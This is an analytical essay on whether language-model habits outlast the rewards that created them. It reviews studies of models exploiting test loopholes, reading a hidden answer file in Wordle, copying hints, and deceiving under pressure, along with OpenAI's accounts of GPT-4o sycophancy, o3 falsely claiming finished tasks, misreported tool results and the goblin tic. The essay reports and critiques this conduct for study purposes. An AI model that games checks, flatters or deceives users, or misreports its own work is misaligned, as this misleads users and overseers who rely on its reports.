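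The experiments on what caused the models to return to cheating are more informative. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini solved enough of them honestly that it never went back, though Llama still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could influence each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating.

GRPO's scoring helps explain this. If only one answer in a group of eight passes, it scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average. If four pass, each scores only 1 standard deviation above it. A single successful cheat is therefore reinforced much more strongly when honest solutions are rare. Anyone who stopped watching at step 20 might have concluded that the models had stopped cheating, when they had only failed to find a method that worked.

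*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a behaviour can leave traces in a model after training removes it. The two reasoning models studied, each with 32 billion parameters, answered factual questions correctly in a neutral setting but often answered falsely when the instructions gave them a motive, such as pleasing the user. Training reduced this deception from 50–67% of test cases to 1–2.5%, but brief fine-tuning in the opposite direction restored most of it.

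Fine-tuning restored the deception far more readily than it created deception in cases where the models had originally been truthful. This is much like savings. But a model may have been truthful in those cases because it was more confident of the answer, which would make it harder to turn deceptive whatever its history. A fairer comparison would use a similar model that had never been deceptive about the questions on which these models were. Such a model would be hard to find, because the models that Tang and Khanna started with already tended to deceive.

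Measurements inside the models also suggest suppression more than erasure. After the training, activity in the models still reflected the pressure to deceive, and later stages of processing shifted in the opposite direction. This fits the idea that extinction adds a second memory that competes with the first, although a similar pattern of activity doesn't show that the mechanism is the same.

One method removed nearly all the deception by training the models to answer as if the pressure were absent, but the models also began to ignore legitimate instructions, such as a request to keep something secret. Tang and Khanna avoided this problem by training the models to acknowledge the pressure and then answer truthfully anyway. They also made the removal withstand the brief fine-tuning they had prepared it for, but the models then made poorer use of their instructions.

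### Habits in the weights and habits in the conversation

A language model can also repeat a behaviour because of earlier text in the conversation, without any change to its weights. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish this from behaviour that comes from the weights by using a fresh start, a new conversation with nothing carried over, not even notes the system wrote for itself. The behaviour comes from the weights if it continues after the fresh start, and the earlier text was sustaining it if it disappears.

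Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, studied repeated cheating within a conversation. Three models, gpt-5-codex, claude-sonnet-4.6 and gemini-3.1-pro, each played 20 series of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and remembered the earlier games in each series. The answer to each game was in a file they could find and read. The models often needed several games to discover the file, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive".

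The experiment can't show that the cheating had become a habit, because cheating continued to work. A model that has found the answers can find them again, so we would expect an agent that acts to win to look again. To test for a habit, the researchers would have to make the file containing the answers useless partway through and see how long the models kept opening it.

The experiment also doesn't establish that one act of cheating caused the next. Suppose a model never notices the file in half of the series, and in the other half it cheats in 90% of games, whatever it did before. It would then cheat in 45% of games overall but in 90% of games that followed an earlier cheat, even though cheating had no effect on later behaviour. Researchers could test for an effect by inserting a record of cheating into the history of randomly chosen series.

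A test can miss a habit that is stored in a model's weights if the habit appears only after a certain cue and the test doesn't include it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on tasks with a loophole and added a sentence hinting at the loophole to the prompt. The models exploited it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the cheating almost disappeared, and they concluded that the behaviour depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalised.

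This conclusion may be too reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues studied a similar technique, inoculation prompting, in which a statement in the training prompt presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. Their models behaved well without the statement, but other statements of a similar form could bring the misbehaviour back, even ones with the opposite meaning. Training had changed the weights, and removing the statement removed only one trigger for the misbehaviour.

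Fixed weights can also keep a model following a rule that no longer works. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that learned through reinforcement learning to copy a hint in the prompt instead of solving a maths problem. It failed when the researchers removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one. But the model had no indication that the hint had become unreliable, so its position was much like that of Thorndike's cats that hadn't noticed the hole in their box.

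### A proposed devaluation test

Schulz and Scheuber also propose a devaluation test for language-model agents. They present it as a design and report no results from it.

An agent would first learn from rewards which response to give to each of several cues. One copy would train briefly and an identical copy for much longer. The experimenter would then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate stage or by telling the agent it is now worthless. Finally, both copies would face the cues again without feedback.

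Schulz and Scheuber designed the test to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people: weak goal-directed control and overly strong habits. If weak goal-directed control is the cause, an agent should keep responding after both short and long training, and it should have a poor grasp of which response earns which outcome. If overly strong habits are the cause, it should keep responding only after long training, even though it knows well what each response earns.

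The researchers would then silence the part of the network that links cues directly to responses. If the habit had been too strong, the agent should now stop working for the worthless outcome, but if goal-directed control was weak, silencing the link should make no difference. This step matters because language models are trained on a great deal of text about habits, so an agent might just be reproducing the habitual behavior that text describes. The researchers would also give a description of the training to another copy that had not gone through it. If that copy behaved the same way, the training might have contributed nothing.

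Silencing a habit requires distinguishing an agent's habitual parts from its goal-directed ones, which may not be possible in an ordinary language model. If the experimenter instead sets the reward to zero without telling the agent, and every answer in that stage earns zero, a method such as GRPO has nothing to learn from and leaves the weights unchanged. The agent would then keep responding because it had no information about the change, and the experimenter could easily mistake this for a habit.

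Telling the agent what each outcome is now worth avoids this problem, as long as the experimenter checks that it has understood. The experimenter could ask it to state the new values or let it choose freely between the outcomes, much as researchers check that a rat refuses the pellets.

Some of the methods needed for a devaluation test already exist. In an earlier experiment, Schulz and Scheuber trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. A devaluation test could use copies matched in the same way but trained for different lengths of time.

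## Habits observed in released language models

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the updated model flattered users. Starting that November, several of the company's newer models mentioned goblins unusually often. In both cases, OpenAI looked for the cause, attributed the habit to particular rewards and changed its training. Its accounts describe habits in a product that hundreds of millions of people were using, but they lack some of the most useful comparisons because OpenAI was trying to fix the product rather than measure how long a habit lasts.

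### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals and chooses the weight of each. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI also believes that the update as a whole weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

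The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thinks they may all have contributed to the flattery when combined. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before its release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured this kind of flattery, usually called sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the trial results and later called that the wrong decision. The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. If those ratings favour flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

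Once the updated GPT-4o was in use, users' ratings could not make it flatter them less, because its weights were fixed. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. The new prompt told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" (Willison 2025, a software developer's blog). OpenAI later said that the flattery was not caused by the old prompt, which had told the model to try to match the user's vibe. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

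This rollback replaced the updated model with an earlier version without extinguishing the updated model's habit of flattery. The speed of the rollback therefore doesn't show how firmly the updated model had learned that habit.

Whether the flattery outlasted its reward is also doubtful. OpenAI lowered its opinion of the ratings, but it did not train the flattering model under new rewards to see whether the flattery would persist. The restraint taught by the main reward signal may be a better example of a behaviour that changed with its reward, since the model showed less restraint when that signal lost influence. Even this is uncertain, because the new version may never have learned the restraint. OpenAI does not specify whether the update started from the previous GPT-4o or from an earlier model.

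### Rewarding GPT-5 for less flattery

While training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-main with the latest version of its predecessor, GPT-4o. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, or 64% lower. In an early trial with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

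A reward against flattery therefore seems to work, though some flattery remained. But GPT-5 was a new model, so the comparison does not show how easily GPT-4o could have unlearned the habit. GPT-5 may also have learned partly to get good scores rather than to avoid flattery, and if OpenAI measured the results with a similar scorer, they would overstate the improvement.

OpenAI tried a similar remedy for false claims. Its model o3 sometimes claimed to have finished tasks that it hadn't. OpenAI notes that models can learn to trick fallible graders because this earns a high reward, but it does not trace o3's false claims to a particular reward. It gave o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking, tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. When a question referred to a missing image, gpt-5-thinking answered deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. When the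 browsing tools were broken, the rates were 11% and 61%.

Both tests closely resemble situations in the training. On a broader benchmark of unanswerable questions, the share that the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. In the retraining experiments with smaller models, behaviour also changed most in the setting where the training took place.

Related false claims continued in later models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's models misstated or invented their tools' results in real conversations. The rate was 65 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 and about 207 for GPT-5.4.

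### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the release, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Neither increase looked especially alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

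At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one option, Nerdy, included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt could explain part of this difference, since a model might mention goblins just because someone has told it to be playful. To check whether a reward was also responsible, OpenAI compared answers with and without creature words that a model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words.

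OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as the model mentioned goblins more often with the prompt, it also mentioned them more often without it, by nearly the same proportion.

Mentions of goblins rose by about the same proportion with and without the prompt, so the reward seems to have raised the log-odds of a goblin by about the same amount in both settings. For a rare word, adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies its probability by a fixed factor. Adding 1, for example, turns a probability of 1 in 1,000 into about 2.7 in 1,000, and 1 in 100,000 into about 2.7 in 100,000. The increase without the prompt would have been much harder to notice in everyday use, because goblins were much rarer without the prompt to begin with.

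### How the goblins reached GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less. This drop did not require any change to the model's weights, because total mentions would fall by about two thirds if Nerdy's users moved to other personalities and saw goblins mentioned at the usual rate there. Someone who saw only the total could easily have concluded that the model was losing the habit.

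GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause of this habit. The company searched the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that contained the two words. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

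OpenAI describes a loop that could produce this result. A reward for playfulness makes answers with creatures more common, and the developer reuses some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning. The model fine-tuned on them then produces more such answers. A new model can pick up the habit this way even if nobody rewards it for mentioning a goblin. Removing the reward would then not be enough to end the habit, because the old examples would still reinforce it, much as old rewards do in a replay buffer.

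OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was also active while it trained GPT-5.5. If it was, GPT-5.5 may have learned from a current reward as well as from old examples, and the case is weaker evidence that the habit outlasted its reward.

OpenAI has since removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Its account gives no results from a model trained after these changes. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI instead added an instruction. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the wording, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request.

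### Old weights, new training or an instruction

Restoring the old weights is the surest way to remove what a bad update taught, because those weights never went through that training and hold no trace of it that a new setting or brief retraining could bring back. But it also brings back the old model's faults and removes whatever the update had improved. Unless the developer also changes the rewards, the next round of training can produce the same habit.

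A rollback also leaves text outside the model's weights unchanged. If GPT-4o had flattered someone in a conversation, the flattery remained there after the rollback and could have influenced the restored model's next answer. OpenAI reports that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that they generally did.

OpenAI lost little by restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, because it had replaced that version only days earlier. To remove the verbal tic of mentioning goblins in the same way, it would have had to go back at least to the model before GPT-5.1 and give up more than five months of improvements.

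Whether retraining leaves a model with the habit of mentioning goblins depends on the model the developer starts from. A model that starts without the habit, and is retrained without rewards or examples that favour goblins, will not have it. But if the starting model already mentions goblins, removing the reward may do little, because answers with and without goblins would then receive the same reward. The developer would have to penalise goblins, or fine-tune the model on answers without them. Even then, the habit might survive in settings that the new training did not cover.

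Filtering the training data has a similar weakness, because a filter removes only the words that someone thought to list. OpenAI found the mentions of raccoons and pigeons only after looking beyond goblins and gremlins. The same reward may have encouraged other habits that are harder to spot than an out-of-place word.

Adding an instruction to the system prompt is the fastest remedy, and OpenAI did this to reduce the flattery on the day it decided that something was wrong. But an instruction leaves the weights unchanged, and OpenAI acknowledges that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does. An instruction also works only where someone has included it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a service that charted the use of creature words by OpenAI's models over time. Arena did not use the instruction about goblins, so it saw GPT-5.5 "run free". OpenAI also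 published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins.

GPT-5.5 learned nothing lasting from the instruction not to mention goblins, so its habit was at full strength all along. If the goblins return when someone removes the instruction, this resembles renewal, except that a rat in extinction has learned something about the box where pressing the lever stopped working.

The remedies also take different amounts of time to put in place, so a developer can use them one after another. OpenAI responded to flattery by adding an instruction within hours, restoring the old weights within days and deploying a model trained with a new reward within months.

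### How far to trust these accounts

Neither investigation had a control group. OpenAI could have tested what caused the flattery by training a separate version of GPT-4o for each combination of user ratings, memory changes and fresher data. Those three changes alone would require eight versions, and the update included other changes. OpenAI reports no such test and calls its explanation an early assessment.

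The evidence on goblins is better, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and tracked the words both with and without the Nerdy prompt. But the answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word. Swapping "goblin" for a duller word and scoring the answer again would help settle this. A training run without the Nerdy reward would show how much of the increase without the Nerdy prompt came from that reward.

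Outside researchers can run controlled tests of this kind on small models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) told Qwen3-4B to act as a nerdy mentor and include a goblin in every answer, then kept the answers that did so as training examples.

OpenAI also chose which habits to investigate and what to publish. Users had already noticed the flattery and the goblins, so the company had good reason to explain them. It would be less likely to write about a habit nobody had noticed, or one more damaging to admit. These cases therefore can't show how common such habits are or how often a remedy fails.

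More systematic measurement would help, but it can also underestimate misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next answer, and counted the misbehaviour. They found that this method would have caught "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before its release. The model sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, however, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between their test conditions and the live product.
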